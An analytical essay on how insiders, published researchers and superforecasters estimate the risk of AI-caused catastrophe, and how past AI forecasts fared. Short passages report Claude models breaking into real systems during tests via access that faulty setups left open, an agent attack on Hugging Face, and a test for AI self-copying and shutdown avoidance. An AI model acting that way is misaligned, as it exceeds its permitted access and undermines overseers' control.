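Palisade's interviews and the July statement give some evidence of what employees think, but neither drew on a representative sample or recorded what anyone thought before they were hired. A better study would ask the same people the same questions at least three times: after they accept a job but before they start, after a year in the job, and after they leave.

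The questions would have to specify one outcome and one date, such as human extinction caused by AI by 2040. They should also cover the steps leading to that outcome, so that researchers could see whether people changed their minds about the speed of progress, alignment or how companies behave. An outside body would need to collect the answers, keep them from employers and follow up with people who resign, since they are likely to differ from those who stay.

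A comparison group is essential, because everyone's estimate may rise in a year like 2026. The best candidates are researchers who nearly got the same jobs and researchers who turned down offers. Neither group is perfect. Some people may turn down offers from AI companies because they fear AI, and using both groups would help to show how much this affects the comparison.

Suppose that new employees put the risk at 12 percent before they start and 18 percent a year later, while the comparison group goes from 8 to 11 percent. The gap between the groups after a year is 7 points. Four of those were there before anyone saw a secret, so they come from selection. The other three come from being inside:

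(18 − 12) − (11 − 8) = 3

Finding an effect of this size would take a fairly large study, because people's estimates are so unstable. If individual changes over a year typically vary by 20 points for unrelated reasons, then by a standard rule of thumb a study would need about 250 people in each group to detect a difference of 5 points, and roughly 700 to detect a difference of 3.

The 3 points would still combine the effects of information with those of culture and money. To separate information from culture, the study could show some outsiders the confidential material without moving them into the company's offices, and compare them with new employees who join teams with little access. If the outsiders became more worried and the employees didn't, information would be the more likely cause. Evaluators such as METR could start small by recording each member's estimates before they see any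 data, and asking similar experts without access for theirs. They should choose at random who gets access first, so that the most curious or most worried people don't end up in one group.

Another test would be to track insiders' estimates over time. If the estimates are lower a year after people leave, when they have new colleagues and no longer hear the arguments every day, culture probably contributed a lot to their worry. If their stated estimates rise sharply in the month they sell their shares, owning them had probably made them reluctant to admit how worried they were, perhaps even to themselves.

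## What do people outside the labs estimate, and why do they disagree?

Most AI researchers have never worked at a frontier company, so company culture and shares can't explain their views on the risk. Two organisations have collected most of their estimates. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences and in a leading journal. The Forecasting Research Institute compares the forecasts of AI experts with those of superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events.

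| Who answered | When | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers (AI Impacts) | October 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| Published AI researchers (AI Impacts) | December 2024 | The same | 10% |
| AI experts (institute's tournament) | 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 12% |
| Superforecasters (institute's tournament) | 2022 | The same | 2.1% |
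| Worried experts (institute's joint project) | 2023 | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptics (institute's joint project) | 2023 | The same | 0.12% |
| AI experts (institute's panel) | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 5% |
| Superforecasters (institute's panel) | May–June 2026 | The same | 2.4% |

Hubinger's "above 10 percent" is a far stronger claim than the panel's 5 percent, though the numbers look fairly close. He was estimating the chance that everyone dies within a decade, while the panel was estimating the chance that at least a tenth of humanity dies by 2100. The panel's median expert put the chance of that smaller disaster at 2 percent by 2050, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. Hubinger's estimate is more than five times as high, for a much worse event in less time.

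### What published researchers say

In the 2023 round, 2,778 researchers each answered a random selection of questions (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent (Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Depending on how AI Impacts worded the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents put the chance of an outcome that bad at 10 percent or more.

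AI Impacts published its latest round in September 2026, from answers collected in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median had doubled to 10 percent, while the mean had risen only two points, to 18.3 percent. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5 to 10. The mean is probably the better guide to how much researchers' views changed. All of these answers came long before the attack on Hugging Face.

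Estimates vary much more among researchers than between the two survey rounds. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania points out that a quarter of respondents in the latest round gave 1 percent or less and a quarter gave 25 percent or more. He concludes that a layperson has no consensus to defer to. He is right that respondents don't agree on a number, but about half of them put the risk at 10 percent or more. Across three versions of the question, roughly 760 published researchers gave an answer that high, and most of them had presumably never seen a frontier company's secrets.

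It is hard to know how well these people represent their field. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses in the latest round, and about 10 percent replied. A reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) objected that even the previous round's 15 percent was too low, since researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened the survey. Grace and colleagues found that most of the groups they could compare had replied at similar rates. This is somewhat reassuring, but it can't show whether worried researchers were more likely to reply than calm ones, because nobody knows what those who didn't reply think. Grace responds in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that critics have underestimated the method because of misunderstandings.

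Small changes in wording can produce very different answers. In the latest round, researchers thought machines would have an even chance of doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but of being able to take over every *occupation* only by 2098. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, and the survey could not explain the 56-year gap. In 2023, people who named the year in which they expected an even chance thought machines would be able to do every task in 17 years, while the answers of those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34. Because answers about timing are this inconsistent, the same population's answers about extinction are probably rough too.

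Researchers look much calmer when an open-ended question asks for their main concern. Portfolio reports that only 3 percent of more than 4,000 AI researchers in a separate study named existential risk. This is consistent with the AI Impacts survey, because a researcher may think there is a 10 percent chance of disaster and still spend more time worrying about fake videos, which 83 percent of that survey's respondents considered a substantial or extreme concern.

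Belief in the risk doesn't determine what people want done about it either. Thirty-four percent of the respondents said a faster global pace of development would make them most optimistic, and 34 percent said a slower one would.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes putting the question about extinction to 241 language models from 33 developers. The models' agreement with the researchers' median is not independent support for it, because they were trained on what people have written. But it suggests that anyone who absorbs the public discussion could easily arrive at "about 10 percent" without inside information.

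### Experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Experts and superforecasters estimated the chances of various disasters, exchanged arguments and could then revise their estimates. Few did, according to Longterm Wiki. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusual.

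The superforecasters' estimate for the century has risen only slightly since then, from 2.1 to 2.4 percent. But their estimate for 2030 rose from 0.01 to 0.1 percent, even though the time remaining had shrunk from eight years at the tournament to about four and a half in 2026. They seem to have concluded that powerful AI could arrive sooner, without becoming much more worried about its consequences.

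The 2026 figures come from the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which puts questions to the same panel in repeated waves. In the wave of May and June 2026, forecasters also considered how their answers would change if AI progressed slowly or rapidly. The slow scenario had AI remaining a capable assistant. In the rapid one, AI could match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity:

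| By | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The panel thought smaller disasters were likely. Its median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70 percent. The public's estimate was lower, at 35 percent.

Outside experts can sound more alarmed than Hubinger when the threshold for catastrophe is low enough. In a study by MIT researchers, 272 experts considered 24 kinds of risk from AI and judged 18 of them more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. However, IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* explains that a catastrophe here could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or severe damage to democracy or privacy. A few large cyberattacks could qualify without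 making human extinction any more likely.

### Where the insiders are in these samples

None of these groups consists only of outsiders. AI Impacts invites people to its survey based on what they have published, wherever they work. According to its write-up, the latest round probably underrepresents researchers at frontier companies, which now publish less in the places the survey draws from. The survey underestimates the field's worry if those researchers are more worried than average, and overestimates it if they are calmer.

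The institute's panel also doesn't separate insiders from outsiders. Of the 277 experts who answered an earlier wave, 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 did research at think tanks, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). "Industry" combines people at frontier companies with everyone else who works with AI commercially. To allow a comparison, the institute would need to report the two groups' risk estimates separately. Field's small survey, in which people in industry answered much like academics, had the same limitation.

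People's estimates may depend more on what they choose to study than on where they work. In February 2026, the median estimate among 59 leaders and thinkers from the existential-risk and AI safety communities was a 25 percent chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. That is well above the median among published AI researchers, even though some of those researchers presumably know much more about building the models.

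### When the two sides sat down together

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven who were sceptical, to find out why they disagreed. The worried participants were all experts on AI or existential risk, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. After the two groups read and debated each other's arguments, the worried group's median estimate of the risk of catastrophe had fallen from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.1 to 0.12 percent.

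The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds about the risk this century. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, they expected the answer to one of the top questions to close only about 5 percent of the gap between them, or 1 point out of 20.

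A frontier company would probably be among the first to learn such an answer. But if these 22 people are typical, most of the disagreement would usually remain even if a test result this important leaked. The 5 percent is an average over possible answers, so a very surprising answer could move people further.

The two groups were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40 percent. Severe harm included extinction, a large fall in population, or very low well-being. The sceptics therefore accepted that AI could go badly, but mainly doubted that it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

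Newcomers may be easier to persuade than people who have already taken a side. Kestin and Soares surveyed 89 people before and after a public event at Harvard in March 2026, where Soares argued that superhuman AI would kill everyone and Kestin raised objections. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

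Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study, and his audience wasn't typical, since its median estimate was about 50 percent before he began. But the pattern is plausible, because people who have already weighed an argument shouldn't change their minds much when they hear it again.

### Does anyone know enough to give a number?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who expect AI to spread slowly, argued in September 2026 that people who forecast extinction from AI draw on no special knowledge, evidence or models. They had made a similar case in 2024. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire by counting past fires, and an astronomer can use a tested theory to predict whether an asteroid will hit the Earth. Extinction by AI has no past cases to count and no tested theory, so forecasters are left with personal judgement, and nobody can check whether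 one forecaster's 10 percent is better than another's 1 percent.

If they are right, people who work at Anthropic learn a great deal about Claude, but that doesn't qualify them to estimate the probability of the end of humanity. The criticism also applies to superforecasters, because being good at predicting elections may not prepare someone to predict something that has never happened.

Worried researchers can reply that they have evidence and models for part of their argument. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reviews what is known about AI doing AI research and finds preliminary evidence that years of progress could take months or less. But this work, like the economists' models of self-improvement, is mainly about how fast AI could progress, and the argument needs several more steps to reach extinction.

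Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest for the last steps. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that even the collapse of civilisation would not imply extinction, because people live all over the world, some depend little on modern infrastructure, and some could adapt after institutions were gone. An AI system that destroyed those institutions would still need a way to kill the survivors. Most public warnings, including Coxon's and Hubinger's, give no probability for that step.

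Hinton partly concedes the point. He told the BBC that "nobody knows how to estimate it," but he still thought 10 percent within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He reasoned that people have never before created beings that may soon be smarter than they are. This is a good reason not to put the risk close to zero, but it supports an estimate of 3 percent or 30 percent about as well as one of 10 percent.

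Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies equally to confident reassurance, since no tested model supports the sceptics' 0.12 percent either. Their critique is therefore no reason to treat the risk as negligible, and a government that refuses to use any estimate still has to decide how much to spend on prevention.

### An ordinary security problem?

Security researchers have a more practical objection to the warnings. Coxon treats the break-ins by AI agents as early signs of a possible catastrophe, but Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the cybersecurity company Trail of Bits, sees them as security incidents, which people have spent decades learning to handle. He told Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, that if the immediate danger is agents touching systems they shouldn't, better security may be a more attainable place to start than alignment.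 The Hugging Face attack partly supports his view, because stronger isolation would probably have stopped it.

Dinaburg limits his claim to the incidents so far and won't predict the future, and he admits that alignment looks much harder than his own work. Other security specialists are less confident in existing defences. Nidhi Aggarwal, chief product officer at the security company HackerOne, told Hall that a large, motivated and intelligent collective of agents will eventually find a way through them. Those defences are also designed for human attackers, who, unlike AI agents, need to sleep.

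Worried insiders answer that better security doesn't explain why the agents tried to break in. Anthropic's own explanation has shifted in that direction. In July 2026 it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests, and described them as failures of operations more than of alignment. After finding a fourth in September, it put more emphasis on alignment, saying that the models' biased reasoning and recklessness had led them to use access that faulty test setups had left open.

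Nonpublic information could help here. METR wants an independent investigation of causes, which could test whether better isolation is enough or whether the same behaviour returns wherever an agent finds an opening. But even a clear answer would apply only to present models, because security that contains all of today's agents might still fail against one that is better at finding weaknesses than the people who maintain the defences.

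### Does working in the industry make someone a worse judge?

Ball thinks that working in the AI industry makes people less reliable commentators on what AI will do to humanity. In Prospect, he argues that companies have set the terms of the debate by cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions ordinary people can't comprehend. The myth implies that AI, as the product of genius, must be extraordinarily powerful and therefore extraordinarily dangerous. Ball objects to this framing more than to any particular probability. He also cites the linguist Emily Bender, who laments "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle".

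Ball points out a real confusion about what AI researchers are experts in. When journalists ask an AI researcher whether humanity will survive, they are mostly asking about epidemics, armies and governments, which the researcher doesn't work on.

Insiders can answer that their own expertise matters too. An epidemiologist is poorly placed to judge whether a model can design a virus or deceive its testers. The surveys also make it hard to blame the fear on the industry alone, since hundreds of published researchers gave estimates of 10 percent or more. Ball could respond that these researchers absorbed the industry's story like everyone else. But Hinton and many academics understand the technology well enough to judge parts of that story for themselves, and philosophers were arguing that AI could be catastrophic before today's AI companies had products.

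Ball's objection is therefore a reason to ask what an insider's claim is about. An Anthropic researcher is better placed than Ball to judge whether Claude is becoming harder to monitor, but no better placed than any other citizen to judge whether governments would notice a slow takeover and stop it.

### Doubts about the technology itself

Other critics think the alarm is premature because they don't expect language models alone to reach human-level AI. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who worked at Meta from 2013 to 2025, argues that a system trained mainly to predict text doesn't learn how the physical world works and so can't plan well in it. He expects human-level AI to need a different design that learns a model of the world and uses it to predict the results of its actions. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that neural networks are unreliable when a situation differs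 from their training data and need to be combined with explicit reasoning about symbols and rules.

If either is right, companies could automate a great deal of programming without getting close to superintelligence, because AI improving AI would reach a limit that more chips and faster coding couldn't remove. The debate also doesn't divide neatly into frightened insiders and sceptical outsiders, since LeCun, a sceptic, spent more than a decade inside a company that builds frontier models.

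Many researchers share the doubt about current methods. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an online poll of 103 researchers by Cybernews in early October 2026. In it, 52 percent said AI at the level of a well-trained person would need a fundamental breakthrough, and only 19 percent thought present methods were enough. Yet 64 percent found it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. The poll is small and came just after a month of alarming headlines, but it shows that researchers can doubt today's methods and still worry about the risk.

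One reason is that AI might help find the missing breakthrough. Worried insiders also point to the speed of recent progress, which is decent evidence that current methods can still improve. But it can't show that those methods will lead to superintelligence, since their limits may not be apparent until someone reaches them.

### How much of the disagreement is about speed?

People who expect faster progress tend to expect more danger. The institute's optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress raises the risk by leaving less time for society and governments to adapt. Most of the forecasters on its panel expect much slower progress than the companies do. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the great majority of forecasts fell far short of the superintelligence that AI leaders warn is imminent.

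Grace and colleagues asked published AI researchers in 2023 about an argument that, once AI does nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast within five years. The median researcher thought there was about an even chance that this was broadly correct. But Hubinger's worry depends on a sort of speed that they thought unlikely. The median researcher gave only a 10 percent chance that AI would become vastly better than people at every profession within two years of machines being able to do every task.

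Companies hold a lot of nonpublic information about the speed of AI progress, and METR's access to Anthropic's data showed that such information can change experts' minds. But by the panel's own estimates, if secret data convinced the median expert that rapid progress was certain, their estimate for 2100 would rise from 5 to about 10 percent, and for 2050 from 2 to 5 percent. Those are large increases, but the expert would still be far below Hubinger, even though the expert's estimate is for a much less extreme outcome. Most of the difference between them must come from what they think powerful AI would do.

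### From skill to power

Coxon expects future systems to "acquire real power and resources". Sceptics wonder how a system that excels at research would do that. One of the institute's forecasters thought the most plausible routes to mass death would probably still involve human decisions, with AI in a supporting role. Others expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into adopting protective rules before anything killed a tenth of the world's population.

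David Krueger, who runs Evitable, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, thinks AI may not need to seize power, because people are handing over more and more of it themselves. He told the Los Angeles Times in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that people increasingly delegate decisions to AI, including whom to kill in a war. Krueger and the forecaster may be describing the same events, but the forecaster sees people in control and Krueger sees them giving control away.

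Nonpublic information from AI companies could settle some of this disagreement. The companies can test whether their models can plan an attack, manipulate people or help make a weapon, and they know how much authority they give AI agents over their own computers. But they can't test how governments or generals would respond, so a secret test can show that a model is capable of something terrible without showing that it would get the opportunity.

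Low forecasts can also be misread because they may depend on how the forecaster expects governments to respond. A reader of Hanania's essay suggested that some optimistic forecasters probably assume governments will ban or restrict the most dangerous AI. Such a forecaster might put the chance of disaster at 2 percent because they expect strict rules. If a politician successfully used that figure to argue against rules, the forecast would then be too low.

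### An event with no precedent

People who agree about speed and power can still start from very different estimates. Some start with the outside view, an estimate based on how similar cases turned out. Humanity has survived every technology it has invented, and most predictions of the end of the world have been wrong, so a forecaster who starts there needs very strong evidence to reach even 1 percent. The worried side thinks these cases aren't similar enough to be useful, because no earlier technology could make its own plans or had the potential to become more intelligent than its inventors. For them, a better comparison might be what happened to other animals once humans became more capable than they were.

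A company's internal data can make one comparison look more apt, for instance if a model repeatedly pursues plans that its developers don't want, but it can't show which comparison is right, because someone still has to judge how much that behaviour resembles the feared event. Humanity's survival so far is also weaker evidence than it appears, because if humanity had died out, nobody would be around to notice. This doesn't show that the risk from AI is high, but it does mean that a sceptic who relies on the historical record and an insider who relies on last month's test results could share all their information and still give very different estimates.

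## How well have insiders' and outsiders' earlier claims held up?

If insiders and sceptics can share all their evidence and still disagree, their earlier forecasts might help outsiders decide whom to trust. Forecasts of extinction can't help, because nobody would be left to score a correct one, and survival barely counts against an incorrect one. Suppose one person gives a 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade and another gives 0.1 percent. If humanity survives, the first had put the chance of that at 90 percent and the second at 99.9 percent:

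0.999 / 0.90 ≈ 1.11

Ten years of survival would favour the sceptic by a factor of only 1.11, which should hardly change anyone's mind.

### Why good forecasts of AI progress are weak evidence about catastrophe

People can score forecasts whose deadlines have passed, such as how well a model would do on a test by a certain date. But someone can be good at these forecasts and bad at forecasting catastrophe. Capability forecasters can extend a measured trend, find out within months whether it held, and adjust, but people forecasting AI takeover have no such trend or feedback. They also have to judge whether alignment will fail and how governments will react, and predicting benchmark scores is poor practice for either. One reader of the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* complained that forecasters grade claims about capabilities rigorously, while nobody can grade a claim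 that a model is aligned until something goes seriously wrong.

By late 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the correlations between participants' accuracy on those questions and their views on existential risk were all close to zero.

This is weak evidence that no link exists. The questions also covered energy and weapons, and the groups of participants had been about equally accurate, so there was little difference in skill to compare. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, so people could score well by expecting little to change, an approach that would fail if something unprecedented happened. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that assumed no change.

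### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

Kokotajlo has published more checkable forecasts than most people who warn of catastrophe. In 2021 he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story about the next five years of AI. Scott Alexander, who later worked with him, claimed in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that "He got it all right" before listing some exceptions. Kokotajlo had expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022. He had expected AI to beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but that also happened in 2022. He had also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda, which did not happen.

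Kokotajlo's record is impressive, but he wrote the story before he joined OpenAI, so it shows how much an outsider can predict without inside information.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, drew partly on experience at OpenAI. They published the scenario in April 2025, a year after Kokotajlo had left the company, and included numbers that they could later grade:

| Prediction for 2025 | In the scenario | In reality |
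|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's revenue, as a yearly rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June | By October |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that the group's quantitative measures were moving at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that pace, progress that takes 13 months in the scenario takes 20 months in reality.

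The grade is 65 percent when the group averages over categories and 75 percent when it averages over individual predictions. The group preferred the lower figure because seven of its fifteen predictions were about computing power. It also admitted a mistake in a graph of the length of coding tasks AI could complete. Progress was slightly ahead of a typical path from the group's model, but only 66 percent as fast as the path in the published graph.

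One measure, how much AI speeds up research on AI software, scored 17 percent, far lower than the rest. In an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, a member of the group explained that the score was low mostly because the group had changed its mind about how much AI was already helping when the scenario began. The group was still wrong, but more about the situation in 2025 than about the speed of change.

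In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the overall grade to between 70 and 90 percent in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and Kokotajlo used 75. The higher grade may not mean that AI had sped up, because AI Futures Project had also dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025, where it had done badly. It called the scenario's account of mid-2026 "more of a miss" because, as far as the group knew, China's government had not merged the country's AI projects. The group's largest numerical error was expecting the public to care much more about AI by then.

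Then METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if METR was right, AI's contribution to the speed of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this had been under 4 percent in even the most aggressive version of their model. Greenblatt's forecast had also been too low. So people with a reputation for overestimating how quickly AI will improve had underestimated the measure that matters most to their argument, although METR's figure is uncertain.

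Kokotajlo's expected dates have moved a lot. He forecasts when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that his median date for this had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months. By August it was November 2027. Lifland, using the same model and data, gave January 2030. Frequent revision is a good habit, but Kokotajlo's date moved by about two years in eight months, which makes it a poor basis for other people's plans.

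It would be unfair to grade the title of *AI 2027* as a prediction. Its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI when they published it, but their median dates were later. The ending in which AI kills nearly everyone comes later still in the scenario, so none of these grades applies to it.

### Aschenbrenner on technology and politics

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team until the company fired him in spring 2024. That June, in a 165-page essay called *Situational Awareness*, he predicted AGI by 2027, trillion-dollar computing clusters and an arms race with China.

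Aschenbrenner's predictions have held up much better on technology than on politics. Dubach (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, counted eight confirmed predictions about technology and infrastructure, such as electricity becoming the main limit on building data centres, and eight failed ones about politics and the economy. Dubach argues that telling one vivid story with dates works when the subject follows a steady trend, such as spending on chips, and fails when it depends on elections or on which executives keep their jobs.

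This split matters because the last steps of the argument for a high risk of catastrophe are about politics. According to Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Aschenbrenner expected the US government to absorb the leading companies into a national project by 2027 or 2028. His forecasts of how governments react to powerful AI are the weaker half of his record, so outsiders have less reason to rely on them.

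Other reviewers found fewer failures. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard from June that shares the essay's title, rates three major predictions as on track, one (that open-source models would fade) as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. *How did Leopold do* (2026) rates revenue as the clearest miss, since he had predicted $100 billion a year by mid-2026 and the best figure in March was $60 billion. One reader thought this wasn't bad, because the March figure was already more than half the predicted amount with months to go.

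Neither review is a very independent check, because the first includes a good deal of AI-written text and Claude did most of the analysis in the second. The disagreement over how to count claims also matters, because a reviewer can improve Aschenbrenner's score by splitting one broad claim about chips into four small ones, without learning anything new about him.

### Promises about automated coding

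In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it in twelve. Other technology leaders also made bold claims, but they disagreed about the timing, Fore (2025) reported in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*.

Amodei's forecast was wrong if he meant the whole world. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined the claim about seven months later and concluded that it was probably wrong even for his own company. But by Anthropic's own count, the share of its code written by AI reached 80 percent in 2026, so someone who ignored Amodei because he was too early would have made a larger mistake than someone who believed him and allowed an extra year.

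According to Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), AI might well have been writing 90 percent of all new code by the time the year was up. The post still called Amodei's prediction facile, because much of this code belongs to programs that nobody would otherwise have written. Suppose programmers write 100 lines a day, and AI adds 900 lines for programs that wouldn't have existed. AI then writes 90 percent of the code, and the programmers are as busy as before. So Amodei could be right about the percentage while readers drew the wrong conclusion about jobs, or about how close AI was to replacing researchers.

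Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, predicted in April 2025 that AI would do "maybe half the development" on one project within a year, according to Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025). In July 2026 he told staff that AI agents had not improved as quickly over the previous four months as he had expected, The Straits Times' *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected* (2026) reports.

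Zuckerberg's error is especially informative because he acted on it. In May, Meta laid off about 10 percent of its workforce and moved roughly 7,000 people to AI teams. When executives planned these changes in January and February, they were "super optimistic" about tools such as Claude Code, and Zuckerberg's top people worried that Meta would adapt too slowly. The executives had inside information about Meta, strong reasons to judge the tools correctly, and many colleagues who agreed with them.

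Zuckerberg's remark also shows how much insiders' impressions can differ between companies. METR later estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its old rate that year. Zuckerberg may have been describing how slowly agents became useful at Meta, which can happen even while the best models improve quickly.

In 2024 Elon Musk, who runs xAI, claimed more boldly that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* rates this mostly false, with the caveat that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. Musk, like Amodei, predicted faster progress than occurred. Both men had reasons to excite investors, so their forecasts aren't a fair guide to what a typical researcher believed.

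### GPT-2

The forecasts above are mostly about what AI could do. In 2019, OpenAI warned that a specific model, GPT-2, could cause harm. This is one of the few early insider warnings of that kind that outsiders can compare with what followed.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced that GPT-2 could write convincing paragraphs on almost any subject. It withheld the full model because it feared people would use it to produce deceptive and abusive text in bulk. Over the next nine months it released larger and larger versions, and two outside researchers published their own copy. OpenAI released the full model in November and reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

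Sceptics often cite OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 as a false alarm, and as a forecast it was one. OpenAI knew the model better than anyone, but the harm depended on whether spammers and propagandists would find it worth using, and OpenAI had no private information about them. The error counts less against OpenAI if it meant the delay as a precaution. A company that sees a 5 percent chance of serious misuse may sensibly wait a few months, even though an immediate release would usually have done no serious harm.

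The episode also did harm, because people who remember a warning about a model that now seems weak have a reason to dismiss the next one, even if it concerns a system thousands of times as capable.

### Outsiders expected too little from AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament is the best record of what outsiders expected before ChatGPT. Its participants underestimated AI on all four measures below. The percentages are the probabilities they gave in 2022 to results that AI later achieved.

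| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

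The tournament's forecasters were most wrong about the Olympiad, where the world's best school students must write full proofs for unusually hard problems. Few forecasters expected AI to reach the gold-medal standard within three years of the tournament, but it did.

The participants' four mistakes came mainly from failing to foresee one large change, a general improvement in language models that raised all the scores. But the median expert overestimated carbon capture, expecting machines to be taking 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, when the real figure was 0.01 million. A general habit of expecting too little from technology therefore can't explain their error about AI.

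The Forecasting Research Institute asked a more relevant question, which was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts gave it 9 percent. The institute will be able to score these forecasts in 2030.

Detailed models did not protect outsiders from the same error. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at a charitable foundation, wrote a long and influential forecast of when transformative AI would arrive. According to a retrospective by Alexander that a reader quotes under *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, she did well on spending and on the price of computing power. But she assumed that algorithms would become 30 percent more efficient each year, and they improved by about 200 percent. Over five years the difference is enormous:

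1.3⁵ ≈ 4

3⁵ = 243

Cotra had said she was least sure of this part. Insiders at the time may have had better information about it, since they could see how much each new training method saved.

Outsiders have since made the opposite mistake too, overestimating AI progress. Forecasters in one survey expected AI to score 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but it scored 81. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* also describes forecasts that were too high, but advises forecasters as a group not to change their views much in response. Forecasters in the survey did, however, underestimate AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

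Outsiders who forecast before ChatGPT greatly underestimated the speed of AI progress, and insiders who gave dates were often somewhat too early. An outsider in 2022 would have forecast capabilities better by moving towards the insiders' view. The panels' estimates of extinction risk could also be too low because they underestimated progress, but the tournament's data don't show that people who foresaw more progress were right to fear it.

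### When people with secrets were more alarmed than the public

Governments and companies have often kept secrets from the public, and those that have since come out are a different kind of evidence.

In 1958 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. Politicians warned of a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. That August an American spy satellite sent back its first photographs of Soviet territory. By September 1961 the agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, far fewer than the United States had. For a time, the people with the best secret information were less worried than the public.

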